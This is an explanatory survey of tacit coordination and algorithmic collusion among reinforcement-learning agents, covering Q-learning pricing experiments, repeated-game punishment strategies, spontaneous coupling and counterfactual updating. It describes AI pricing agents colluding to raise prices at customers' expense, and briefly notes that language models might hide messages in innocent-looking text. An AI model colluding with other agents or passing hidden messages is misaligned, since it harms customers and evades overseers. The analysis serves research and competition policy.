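# Tacit coordination in multi-agent reinforcement learning: how agents cooperate or collude without communicating

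## What it means for agents to coordinate without communicating

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to repeat the actions that brought high rewards. Because the reward usually also depends on what the other agents do, the agents can end up acting together. For example, pursuers may close in on a target from different sides, bidders may avoid bidding on each other's keywords, and two shops may keep their prices high. This is tacit coordination if the agents exchange no messages and have made no agreement.

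Computer scientists have studied tacit coordination mostly with teams in mind, while economists have focused mostly on cartels. The two literatures overlap in research on pricing software. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reported that simple learning programs in a simulated market came to charge well above the competitive price, though they were not instructed to and could not communicate. Much of the later work repeats, extends or disputes that experiment.

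### Learning in a shared environment

The usual formal setting is a Markov game, which has a set of states and a set of actions for each agent. The current state and all the agents' actions determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. At every step, the agents observe all or part of the state and choose their actions simultaneously. With a single agent, this is a Markov decision process, the standard problem in reinforcement learning. For two shops setting daily prices, the state might be yesterday's prices, each shop's action its price today, and its reward today's profit. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

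An independent learner learns only from its own observations and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. In centralised training, by contrast, the agents share one set of value estimates while they learn and act separately only afterwards. This suits a team with one owner, but competing firms are unlikely to train their agents this way, so most of the evidence on silent collusion comes from independent learners.

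The learning method in most of these experiments is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The learner keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a: its current estimate of what it will earn in the long run if it takes a in s and chooses well from then on. Suppose that it takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and finds itself in state s′. It then changes that one entry and leaves the rest of the table alone:

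Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the new state. The square bracket contains the prediction error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action from the new state, minus the table's old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this error added to the old estimate, so old experience persists longer when α is low. The discount factor γ, which economists often write as δ, is the weight on the next period relative to the present one. A learner with γ = 0 considers only the current reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 in every period forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

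A learner that always took its highest-rated action would never test whether the other actions were better than their ratings. So it picks an action at random with probability ε, the exploration rate. Some experimenters hold ε fixed. Calvano and colleagues start it at 1, which means purely random play, and shrink it as e^(−βt), where t counts the periods. They concentrate on β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, which halves ε about every 173,000 periods.

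For one agent in an environment with fixed rules, mathematicians have proved that Q-learning finds the best policy, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and exploration fades in the right way. The proof does not carry over to several learners. Each agent's table has entries only for its own actions, but its rewards also depend on the other agents' actions, which change as those agents learn. Calvano and colleagues state that there is no guarantee in advance that such agents will settle on stable policies, or that those policies will be good replies to one another, so researchers have to run the agents to find out.

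### Messages, agreements and silence

Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) opens with two widget merchants who meet in a tavern to discuss raising their prices together. If they had gone through with it, that would have been explicit collusion, because they communicated and agreed. If each had instead watched the other's shop window and both had gradually raised their prices, they would have done so without communicating. Dorner (2021) makes the same distinction in *Algorithmic collusion*. Explicit collusion involves communication about the joint strategy, while in tacit collusion firms adapt their behaviour towards such a strategy without that communication.

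In software, we can distinguish fairly exactly between agents that communicate and agents that don't. Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, study pursuers that chase a faster evader. With explicit communication, a pursuer can send messages as well as move, and its teammates receive those messages as an extra input. Without it, a pursuer sees only where everyone is. Its teammates' positions still give it information, but only as a by-product of the chase. Coordination can therefore be tacit even when information flows between agents, provided they have no way to send messages and don't hide messages in their other actions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) documents the possibility that language models hide messages in innocent-looking text, which would be explicit communication carried out in secret.

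Coordination is tacit only if the people behind the agents have not made an agreement either. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) disputes that pricing programs meet this condition. It argues that the programs reach highly collusive prices only when their learning parameters match, and that designers who bring about the match are colluding explicitly, whatever their programs do afterwards. That seems right for designers who arrange the match with each other. But two firms that each kept the same vendor's default settings would also have matching programs, without having agreed on anything. The difference matters because competition law mostly targets agreements.

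Agents that exchange no messages can still affect one another through several channels. They share a state, so one agent's changes to the environment become part of what another observes. Biologists call coordination through such traces stigmergy. The agents' experience is also correlated, because their rewards depend on the same joint actions. Those rewards may overlap, fully in a team with a common goal and partly in many other settings. Finally, the agents may be alike. Copies of one program, or models from the same training process, tend to make the same choice in the same situation. Several channels can operate at once. For example, two copies of a pricing program in one market share a state, have correlated experience and are alike, even though their profits are entirely separate.

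### The investment game

The simplest test case comes from Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. Two players each hold 2 dollars. Each may put the money into a common pool or keep it. The pool grows by a factor g, somewhere between 1 and 2, and the players then split it equally, whether or not they paid in. If both invest, the pool is 4g and each receives 2g. If one invests, each receives g from the pool, and the player who held back still has the original 2. If neither invests, both have 2. For g = 1.8 the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

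| | Other player invests | Other player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | 3.6, 3.6 | 1.8, 3.8 |
| **Keep** | 3.8, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

A player who invests 2 gets back only g, and the other player also receives g. Each player therefore earns 2 − g more, here 0.2, by keeping the money, whatever the other player does. Yet if both keep it, each ends up with 1.6 less than if both had invested. A game with this structure is a social dilemma, and this one is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which investing counts as cooperation and keeping the money as defection.

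An agent's best response is the policy that earns it the most given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies, so none can gain by changing its policy alone. When the investment game is played once, the only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to keep their money, but repeating the game can add other equilibria.

The game also shows that an independent learner learns only from its own actions and rewards. Banchio and Mantegazza give their Q-learners no memory of earlier rounds, so each holds only two estimates, one for investing and one for keeping. They set the learning rate α to 0.05 and the discount factor γ to 0.9, which makes joint investment forever worth 36 and joint keeping 20. Suppose a learner currently values investing at 30 and keeping at 28, and invests. If the other player also invests, the step is worth 3.6 +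 0.9 × 30 = 30.6, and the estimate for investing rises to 30.03. If the other player keeps its money, the step is worth 1.8 + 27 = 28.8, and the estimate falls to 29.94. The learner has no record of why the two results differ. In both cases its estimate for keeping stays at 28, because it did not try keeping. With an exploration rate ε of 0.1 and two actions, it will try the lower-rated action about once in twenty rounds.

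### The logit pricing market

The other test case is the market in which Calvano and colleagues ran their experiment. It has since become a common test bed: *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) uses it for neural networks, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) for language models. Two firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same time in every period. Economists call price competition of this kind Bertrand competition. Each firm's sales follow the logit formula, a standard model of how buyers divide themselves among options. For firm 1 they are

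q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + 1 ]

and its profit is (p₁ − c) · q₁. Here a is the quality of the product, c the cost of making one unit, and μ a measure of how different the two products are in buyers' eyes; as μ approaches zero they become perfect substitutes and the cheaper one takes every sale. The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying neither. The usual values are a = 2, c = 1 and μ = 0.25, and they fix two benchmarks. One is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, in which each firm's price is a best response to the other's. The other is the joint monopoly, the price that a single owner of both firms would choose.

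| | Price | Sales per firm | Profit per firm | Customers who buy neither product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | 1.473 | 0.471 | 0.223 | 6% |
| **Joint monopoly** | 1.925 | 0.365 | 0.337 | 27% |

This too is a social dilemma. If both firms charge 1.925 and one cuts its price for one period to its best response, about 1.66, that firm earns 0.412 instead of 0.337. Its rival earns 0.201, less than it would earn under ordinary competition.

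Q-learning needs a finite list of actions, so experimenters replace the continuous price with a grid. Calvano and colleagues used 15 prices, from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the monopoly price. Each learner remembers both firms' prices from the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 states. With 15 actions in each state, each firm's table has 3,375 entries.

### Cooperation or collusion

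In both games, each player gains by defecting, but both do better when neither defects than when both do. Machine-learning researchers call this mutual restraint cooperation and mostly count it a success, while economists who see it in a market call it collusion. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, use both words for the same result because they treat the dilemma as a simplified market. The difference is whether the restraint harms anyone outside the game. The investment game involves only the two players, but the pricing market also has customers. When the firms move from the Nash price to the monopoly price, customers who still buy pay nearly a third more, and the share who go without rises from 6% to 27%. Tacit collusion is therefore tacit coordination that benefits the agents at the expense of others.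 Dorner similarly describes collusion as an antisocial kind of cooperation.

Many economists require more than high prices before they call an outcome collusion. Calvano and colleagues write that collusion "is not simply a synonym of high prices" and requires a reward-punishment strategy, which keeps to the high price and retaliates to make undercutting unprofitable. They require this because prices can also be high by mistake. In an earlier experiment by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, learners with no memory and no regard for the future held back output even more than far-sighted ones did, although they could neither punish nor be deterred by punishment. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to discard programs that make this kind of mistake, so they think competition authorities have little reason to worry about them. Banchio and Mantegazza are more concerned. They describe a way learners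 can sustain high prices without any retaliation, and they call that collusion too. Customers pay the same in either case. It seems best to ask separately who bears the cost of the coordination and what sustains it, because evidence about one often doesn't settle the other.

### The profit index and the price index

To compare experiments, researchers place each outcome on a scale between the two benchmarks. The profit index, Δ, is the share of the gap between Nash profit and joint-monopoly profit that the firms capture:

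Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The price index does the same with prices. Papers use different names for these measures. Calvano and colleagues call Δ the "profit gain". *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) calls the profit measure a "collusion index", but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, use "collusion index" for the price measure.

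The price index and the profit index are not interchangeable. In their replication of the Calvano experiment, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found an average price of about 1.775. The price index is then (1.775 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473) = 0.302 / 0.452, or about 0.67. If both firms charge exactly 1.775, each earns 0.322, and the profit index is (0.322 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223) = 0.099 / 0.114, or about 0.87. Profit changes little near the monopoly price, so firms whose price is two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level already earn most of the extra profit. A price index of 0.67 in one study and a profit index of 0.87 in another may therefore reflect the same behaviour.

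The price and profit indices can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) measured a small, untrained language model that priced so far above the monopoly level that its price index was 13.1. Few customers bought at that price, and its profit index was −1.69. Small positive values also call for caution, because the exact Nash price is not on the 15-price grid, and firms that merely settle on the nearest price above it show a Δ of about 0.12.

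Neither index shows how a firm would respond if its rival cut its price. Tran and Yu trained two more agents, paired each with a copy of itself, and obtained a profit index of 0.96 for both pairs. They then forced one firm in each pair to undercut the other. In the first pair the other firm did not react, and undercutting was profitable, while in the second it matched the cut in full, and undercutting lost money.

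## Repeated-game theory: how threats can sustain cooperation

Two firms that compete only once will both undercut the monopoly price. If they compete every day, a firm that undercuts today must also consider what its rival will charge tomorrow. Game theorists worked out when the rival's expected response is enough to keep prices high without any agreement. They assumed fully rational players who know the payoffs and each other's strategies and calculate the consequences of every move.

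### Permanent retaliation

A trigger strategy starts by cooperating and switches to punishment once anyone defects. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) specifies a version in which the switch is permanent. In the pricing market, firms using this version charge the monopoly price until one of them charges a different price, and then they all charge the Nash price forever.

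Let C be a firm's profit per period while everyone keeps to the monopoly price, D the most it can earn in one period by undercutting, and N its Nash profit. With a discount factor γ, keeping to the price for ever is worth C/(1 − γ). Undercutting brings D once and N in every later period, which is worth D + γN/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that the firm does at least as well by keeping to the price if C ≥ (1 − γ)D + γN, or

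γ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

The threat deters a rational firm only if its rivals would carry it out. Here they would, because once every firm expects the others to charge the Nash price in all later periods, its best response is to charge that price too. Game theorists call such strategies a subgame perfect equilibrium because they remain a Nash equilibrium after any history of play, including histories that would not occur if every firm followed them.

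The condition is easy to work out for the logit market. *Who Leads and Who Collects* uses a four-firm version with the same costs and product quality, so the two can be compared.

| | Two firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Monopoly price** | 1.925 | 2.054 |
| **Nash profit per firm (N)** | 0.2229 | 0.0815 |
| **Monopoly profit per firm (C)** | 0.3375 | 0.2011 |
| **Best undercutting price** | 1.66 | 1.61 |
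| **Profit from undercutting (D)** | 0.4117 | 0.3552 |
| **Lowest sufficient discount factor** | 0.39 | 0.56 |

Undercutting earns a firm an extra 0.074 in profit when there are two firms. The gain rises to 0.154 with four, because the firm takes customers from three rivals instead of one. The loss in each period of retaliation hardly changes, rising from 0.115 to 0.120. Firms therefore have to be more patient to sustain the monopoly price when there are more of them.

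*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) derives the same pattern for firms that sell identical products. A firm that undercuts its rivals takes the whole market, and retaliation then drives profits to zero, so the threshold discount factor for n firms is 1 − 1/n, which is 1/2 for two firms, 2/3 for three and 3/4 for four. Below this threshold, firms cannot sustain any price above cost. With differentiated products, firms that are too impatient to sustain the monopoly price can still sustain a lower one. In the two-firm logit market, firms need a discount factor of only about 0.24 to sustain a price of 1.775, the average in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's replication.

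These thresholds are low. If γ reflects only an interest rate R per period, then γ = 1/(1 + R), and a threshold of 0.39 means that collusion is sustainable unless interest exceeds about 150% per pricing period. Firms that change prices weekly or daily are far more patient than that. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, like Calvano and colleagues, set γ to 0.95. Impatience is therefore unlikely to keep prices down in these markets, and whether the firms can find a collusive strategy matters much more.

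### Catching secret price cuts

The calculation assumes that rivals notice the undercutting at once. Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) argued that the main obstacle to collusion is that they may not. A seller who loses customers has to decide whether a rival has secretly cut its price or the loss is just bad luck.

Carlton and Peltzman's *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) illustrates the difficulty of detecting cheating with 60 buyers who each roll a die every week to choose among six sellers. Each seller expects ten sales, but the standard deviation is 2.9, or 29% of the average, so a few weeks of low sales are weak evidence that a rival is cheating. With four sellers, each expects 15 sales and the standard deviation falls to 22% of the average, which makes cheating easier to detect. In Stigler's model, the number of customers that a price-cutter can take from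 one rival without arousing suspicion depends little on how many rivals there are, so the total gain from cheating rises roughly in proportion to the number of rivals.

Stigler's evidence was weaker than his argument. Among AM radio stations in four American states, counties with 10% more stations had advertising rates only about 0.7% lower, an estimate he could not clearly distinguish from zero. Later laboratory experiments with people do support the prediction that collusion is harder with more firms. In the standard pricing simulations, however, every learner sees all the prices from the previous period, so the firms don't face Stigler's problem of detecting secret price cuts. His reasoning also implies that publishing prices can help sellers more than buyers, because it exposes price-cutters.

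### Harsher punishments

Returning to the Nash price is a fairly mild punishment, and Friedman's result covers only outcomes that give every player more than a single-period Nash equilibrium would. The folk theorem covers more outcomes. According to the lecture notes *Infinitely Repeated Games*, it got its name because game theorists knew some version of it well before anyone published one. The theorem uses each player's minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs above their minimax payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. For three or more players, they added a condition that ensures the group can reward those who punish.

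Punishers may need a reward because a harsh punishment can hurt them too. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, found a simple way to make such punishments credible. The players need one path for cooperation and one punishment path for each player. Whenever a player departs from the current path, even if that path is itself a punishment, everyone goes to the start of that player's punishment path, however serious the departure was. A player who tries to escape its punishment early therefore has to restart it. Abreu proved that these strategies can produce every outcome of any subgame perfect equilibrium in pure strategies. He called the collection of worst credible punishments, one for each player, an optimal penal code.

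The punishment can be short. Abreu's earlier work on oligopoly, summarised in *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005), gives a central role to two-phase punishments, in which a severe phase comes before a return to better terms. In the two-firm logit market, suppose that after any departure both firms sell at cost for one period, earning nothing, and then return to the monopoly price. A firm that undercuts gains 0.074 and loses 0.337 one period later, so it is deterred if γ is at least 0.22. During the punishment, it could earn 0.069 by raising its own price to about 1.32, but that would restart the punishment and delay the return to monopoly profit by a period, so it complies if γ is at least 0.20. Permanent reversion to the Nash price requires γ of at least 0.39, so one period at cost works for less patient firms. The learners of Calvano and colleagues cannot punish this harshly, because the lowest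 price on their grid is 1.43.

### Price wars without cheating

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models collusion among firms that cannot see how much their rivals produce. Each firm chooses its own output and sees the market price, which depends on total output and on random changes in demand that nobody observes directly. A low price could therefore come from weak demand or from a rival that produced too much.

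The firms restrict output as long as the market price stays above a trigger price. If it falls below, they all produce the larger quantities of the single-period Nash equilibrium for a fixed time and then return to restricting output. A firm that overproduces earns more at once but makes such a price war more likely, and in equilibrium these two effects balance. No firm ever cheats, but price wars still break out when demand is weak. The firms take part even though they know nobody has cheated, because restraint would no longer be profitable if low prices had no consequences.

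In Green and Porter's example, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in each normal week, and a price war lasts ten weeks, so the industry has about one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time in one. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. A sharp fall in prices is therefore poor evidence that collusion has failed. Green and Porter accept that firms might arrive at such a scheme tacitly, but they think an explicit agreement is more natural because the scheme is complex and requires close coordination.

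### Changing partners

Retaliation seems harder still when players keep changing partners and don't recognise each other. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation even though its members know only their own experience. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, explains the argument using a population that is randomly paired in every period to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player cooperates until they see a defection in one of their own matches, and defects from then on. One defection therefore spreads from pair to pair and eventually harms the player who started it. If players are patient enough, this future loss deters them from defecting first.

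The threat can fail because the first victim of a defection may prefer to keep cooperating, since defecting would spread the contagion that will later harm it. Kandori's theorem therefore requires that a player lose a lot by cooperating with a defector, and Pei points out that this loss has to be implausibly large in a big community. In the investment game the loss is only 0.2 dollars. Cooperation is also fragile, because one mistake eventually destroys it everywhere.

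Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, made the punishment milder. After each period, all players see the same random number, which with some probability signals an amnesty that returns everyone to cooperation. Contagion then does less damage, so a victim is more willing to pass it on. Ellison proved that if players are sufficiently patient, some amnesty probability makes victims willing to punish and still deters the first defection. Cooperation also survives small, independent mistakes. Permanent defectors are a harder problem, because a player who has met several of them may see no point in cooperating after an amnesty.

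Punishment is easier to sustain in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in many markets, because a player who punishes by defecting also gains at once. Pei contrasts this with markets where buyers choose whether to trust sellers. A buyer cheated by one seller gains nothing by refusing the next, who is probably honest, so simple contagion fails. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) solve this problem by delaying the punishment until the buyer can expect many others to be punishing too. But the strategies become elaborate, and they work only if the whole community follows the same one.

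### What the theory leaves open

The folk theorem allows too many outcomes to be much use for prediction. In the investment game with g = 1.8, permanent retaliation can sustain joint investment if γ is at least 0.11. With γ = 0.9, it is therefore an equilibrium for both players to invest forever, but so is keeping their money forever. In a third equilibrium, one player always invests and averages 3.24 dollars a round, while the other skips every fifth round and averages 3.64. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that economists can identify the possible equilibria of an industry but cannot predict which will emerge. Carlton and Peltzman similarly point out that Stigler never explained how firms settle on a price. People who cannot talk may settle on a focal point, an option that stands out, but the payoffs need not make any option stand out.

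The results also depend on what the players believe about the end of the game. If both know which round is the last, neither can punish a defection in it, so both defect. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters can avoid this by leaving the end open. *Who Leads and Who Collects* does so by telling the language models in the prompt that the game lasts an unknown number of rounds. Fudenberg and Maskin also proved that a small chance of facing an irrational opponent can restore cooperation in a long but finite game. The possible outcomes then depend on the kind of irrationality, so the problem of choosing among equilibria returns.

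Finally, the theory assumes that the players already understand the game. Green and Porter's firms know one another's costs and have correct expectations, which the paper justifies by assuming a stable industry. Learning agents have to discover what their actions earn while their rivals' behavior is also changing. A proof that a collusive equilibrium exists shows that rational firms would have no reason to leave it, but gives little reason to expect learners to find it.

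### Recognising a reward-punishment strategy

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take two requirements for a true reward-punishment strategy from the work of Friedman and Abreu. The strategy must enforce a path by responding to departures in a way that makes them unprofitable. Carrying out the punishment must also be in the punisher's own interest.

Experimenters can test whether a trained agent's threat deters undercutting and whether it is credible. They force a rival to undercut the high price and observe how the agent responds. The threat is a deterrent if the response leaves the rival with less discounted profit than it would have earned by keeping to the high price. It is credible if the agent does at least as well by punishing the cut as by ignoring it. Agents with no memory or no regard for the future, like some of Waltman and Kaymak's, cannot meet both conditions.

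Testing one forced undercut is not enough to establish deterrence, because some other departure might be profitable. *Infinitely Repeated Games* gives a rule that shortens the search for one. If a firm can't profit from a single departure followed by a return to the strategy, it can't profit from a longer series of departures either. This holds only if the check covers every situation, including those in the middle of a punishment. In the two-firm market with 15 prices and one period of memory, that means checking 14 alternatives in each of 225 states, or 3,150 single departures for each firm. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead hold one agent's trained policy fixed and calculate the most profitable reply to it, which may involve a long series of departures.

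Some price patterns are less informative about whether firms use a reward-punishment strategy. A return to high prices after a price war fits a temporary punishment, but the lack of a return doesn't rule out punishment, because prices never recover under Friedman's permanent punishment. A price war that follows a price increase doesn't rule out a reward-punishment strategy either, since a trigger strategy may respond to any departure from the agreed path, including a higher price. Where actions are hidden, as in Green and Porter's model, punishment can begin even when no firm has departed from that path.

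## Learning theory: how independent learners reach cooperation without threats

In repeated-game theory, firms cooperate because each expects the others to retaliate if it defects. A learner with no memory of earlier rounds cannot retaliate or tell when a rival is retaliating. Yet two such learners can cooperate almost all the time because their experience is correlated, meaning that each tends to cooperate in the rounds when the other does.

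The investment game shows how much correlation this takes. A learner without memory compares only what its two actions have earned. Suppose the other player also invests in a share m₁ of the rounds in which the learner invests, and also keeps its money in a share m₂ of the rounds in which the learner keeps. Investing then earns g + g·m₁ on average and keeping earns 2 + g − g·m₂, so investing looks better if

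m₁ + m₂ > 2/g

If the other player's choices are unrelated to the learner's, the two shares add up to exactly 1. Since 2/g is always more than 1, the learner correctly finds that keeping earns more. With g = 1.8, the sum has to exceed 1.11 for investing to look better. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) calls this kind of matching synchronicity and shows that it can arise even when neither learner knows the other exists.

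### Spontaneous coupling

Banchio and Mantegazza found that ordinary Q-learners produce such a correlation by themselves, although each experiments independently. They call the effect spontaneous coupling.

Random updates are easier to analyse in a limiting case, where the learners play n times as often and each update is 1/n as large. As n grows, the jagged path of the estimates converges to a smooth curve, along which each estimate changes at its expected rate. That rate is the product of the learning rate, how often the learner tries the corresponding action, and the average prediction error when it does.

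Write C for investing (cooperating) and D for keeping the money (defecting). While both learners prefer C, each plays D with probability ε/2, because half of its random choices happen to be C. The two estimates of each learner then change as follows:

dQ_C/dt = α (1 − ε/2) [ (1 − ε/2)·2g + (ε/2)·g + γQ_C − Q_C ]

dQ_D/dt = α (ε/2) [ (1 − ε/2)(2 + g) + (ε/2)·2 + γQ_C − Q_D ]

The first two terms in each bracket give the average reward when the other player cooperates with probability 1 − ε/2. The equations differ mainly in the factor in front. With ε = 0.1, the learner updates its estimate for C in 95% of rounds and its estimate for D in only 5%.

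These learners never settle into preferring C. With g = 1.8, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the estimate for C would approach 35.1 if both went on cooperating, but the estimate for D would approach 35.3. The difference is 2 − g at any exploration rate, so D always overtakes C eventually. Joint defection is stable. If both learners prefer D, its estimate settles at 20.9 and the estimate for C at 20.7, so both continue to prefer D.

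The events after D overtakes C are easiest to follow one round at a time. In this example, two learners, A and B, have a learning rate of 0.05 and estimates near 35. A has just started to prefer D after some profitable experiments, while B still prefers C.

| | A's estimate for C | A's estimate for D | B's estimate for C | B's estimate for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 35.10 | 35.12 | 35.10 | 35.05 |
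| **After A defects and B cooperates** | 35.10 | 35.13 | 35.01 | 35.05 |
| **After both defect** | 35.10 | 35.06 | 35.01 | 34.97 |

In the first round, B earns only 1.8 by cooperating. Its estimate for C falls below its estimate for D, so it defects in the second round. Both learners now earn 2 by defecting, far less than their estimates for D, so those estimates fall. Their estimates for C stay the same because neither learner tried C. Both therefore prefer C again in the third round, and they cooperate until experiments push up the estimate for D once more.

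Each learner followed its own estimates. B did not punish A, and A did not return to cooperation to avoid punishment, although the sequence looks like a short price war followed by forgiveness. The estimate for C stays high because each learner mostly tries C while the other is cooperating too. To discover that C does badly against defection, a learner would have to keep cooperating while the other defected, but the two switch too close together for that to happen.

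In the continuous-time limit, the cycle shrinks to a single point at which the two estimates are equal. Banchio and Mantegazza calculate this shared estimate as

Q* = [ 1 + g + √( (g − 1)(g − 1 − εg + ε²g/2) ) ] / (1 − γ)

In the example it is about 35.1, between the value of permanent joint defection (20) and that of permanent joint cooperation (36). At this point the learners divide their time between the two actions so that the changes cancel out. While both prefer C, the estimate for D rises by 0.0094α per round relative to the estimate for C. While both prefer D, it falls by 1.27α per round. One round of joint defection therefore undoes about 134 rounds of cooperation, and the learners prefer to cooperate about 99% of the time.

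The cooperative point exists only if the exploration rate is below

ε(g) = 1 − √( (2 − g)/g )

For g = 1.8 this threshold is 0.667, far above the 0.1 or less that experimenters usually choose. More exploration would keep the estimate for C up to date during joint defection, so the learners would find out that C is no longer worth playing.

| Growth factor g | Threshold exploration rate | Shared estimate at ε = 0.1 | Time cooperation is preferred at ε = 0.1 |
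|---|---|---|---|
| **1.2** | 0.18 | 23.3 | 86% |
| **1.5** | 0.42 | 29.2 | 97% |
| **1.8** | 0.67 | 35.1 | 99% |

With ε fixed at 0.1, cooperation disappears abruptly once g falls below about 1.105. Just above that value, the learners still prefer to cooperate about half the time, and below it they always end up defecting.

Neither the threshold nor the share of time spent cooperating depends on the discount factor, γ. Permanent retaliation sustains cooperation in this game only if γ is at least 0.11, but coupling works just as well at γ = 0, so making the agents impatient does not prevent it.

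Even below the threshold, learners that start with low estimates for cooperation can settle into joint defection. In their simulations, Banchio and Mantegazza start every estimate above 36, so that each action at first returns less than expected and the learners try both. The threshold also assumes that the two learners start with equal estimates. Without this assumption, the equations become chaotic, and the distance between two runs that began almost identically grew by 20 orders of magnitude. The learners still spent over 90% of the time close to the point where each rates its two actions equally, and the predicted share of cooperation fitted the simulations fairly well. For unequal starting estimates, the evidence for coupling therefore comes from simulation, not proof.

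The effect also occurs in games with more than two actions. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers whose Q-learners chose which of three search keywords to bid on. Two of the keywords were the advertisers' brand names, and the third was neutral. Bidding on all three was each advertiser's best choice whatever the other did. In 18 of 50 runs, however, both learned not to bid on the other's brand, which doubled their average payoff from 0.3 to 0.6 per round. Occasionally one learned that bidding on its rival's brand was profitable, and both went back to bidding on all three keywords. After a period of low payoffs, they returned to splitting the market.

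### Learning from actions not taken

If coupling arises because learners get too little information about the action they are not using, then updating the estimates for both actions in every round should remove it. In this method, called counterfactual updating, the learner also works out what the unused action would have earned against the other player's choice in that round, and updates its estimate for that action too.

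The investment game shows why this works. When a learner updates both estimates at once, the discounted future value is the same for both and cancels out of the difference. All that remains is the 2 − g that keeping the money always earns over investing, so the lead of D over C changes by a simple rule:

lead ← (1 − α) · lead + α (2 − g)

This converges to 2 − g, which is 0.2 here, whatever the other player does. With α = 0.05, a learner that initially values cooperation 1 dollar more than defection prefers defection after 35 rounds and never switches back.

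Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that in any game with a dominant strategy, meaning an action that is best whatever the others do, a learner that updates all its estimates at the same rate ends up playing it. This holds even if the other players use different algorithms. In games without a dominant strategy, such learners still abandon every action that can be ruled out by repeatedly deleting dominated ones. A learner can equalise the rates through counterfactual updating or by trying every action equally often, but the second method prevents it from ever using what it has learned.

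The theorem explains a contrast that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes reported in 2022. In their simulations, as Banchio and Mantegazza describe them, two firms sold identical goods that cost 2 to make and chose among 100 prices up to 10. When each firm updated only the estimate for the price it had charged, prices stayed above the competitive level. When each firm updated the estimates for all prices, holding the rival's price fixed, the prices charged became competitive. The theorem predicts that firms updating all their estimates end at one of the two lowest prices above cost, 2.03 or 2.13.

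To work out full counterfactuals, a firm must know its rival's price and how customers would have responded if it had charged a different price. In practice, less information may be enough to reduce collusion. Conjeaud (2026) reports in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* that Asker and his co-authors found that collusion fell substantially when the learners knew only that demand falls as price rises. An auction platform can also supply the missing information. Google tells bidders in its display auctions the minimum bid that would have won, so they can work out what any other bid would have earned.

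### Randomness and unequal exploration

Synchronicity is most extreme between learners that do not randomise. A bandit algorithm learns the average reward of each action without tracking any state. Upper confidence bound algorithms, a well-known family of bandit algorithms, always pick the action with the highest total of average reward plus a bonus for being rarely tried. Two copies with the same history make the same choice, so m₁ and m₂ both equal 1. Each copy therefore averages 3.6 from investing and 2 from keeping, and learns to favour investing.

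*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) summarises an earlier result of this kind by Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021). Two sellers used the same algorithm to learn what each of their own prices earned, and ignored each other. After two rounds their internal records matched, and from the third round on they always chose the same action. The analysis assumed demand without noise. Douglas and colleagues point out that the result is sensitive to random variation in rewards, which would give the sellers different records.

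Douglas and colleagues extend the analysis to a broad range of bandit algorithms in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two deterministic learners of the same kind always end up cooperating. Learners that randomise at first and gradually stop sometimes cooperate, depending on which choices coincided early on. Learners that never stop randomising, such as those that explore at a constant rate ε, do not cooperate in the long run.

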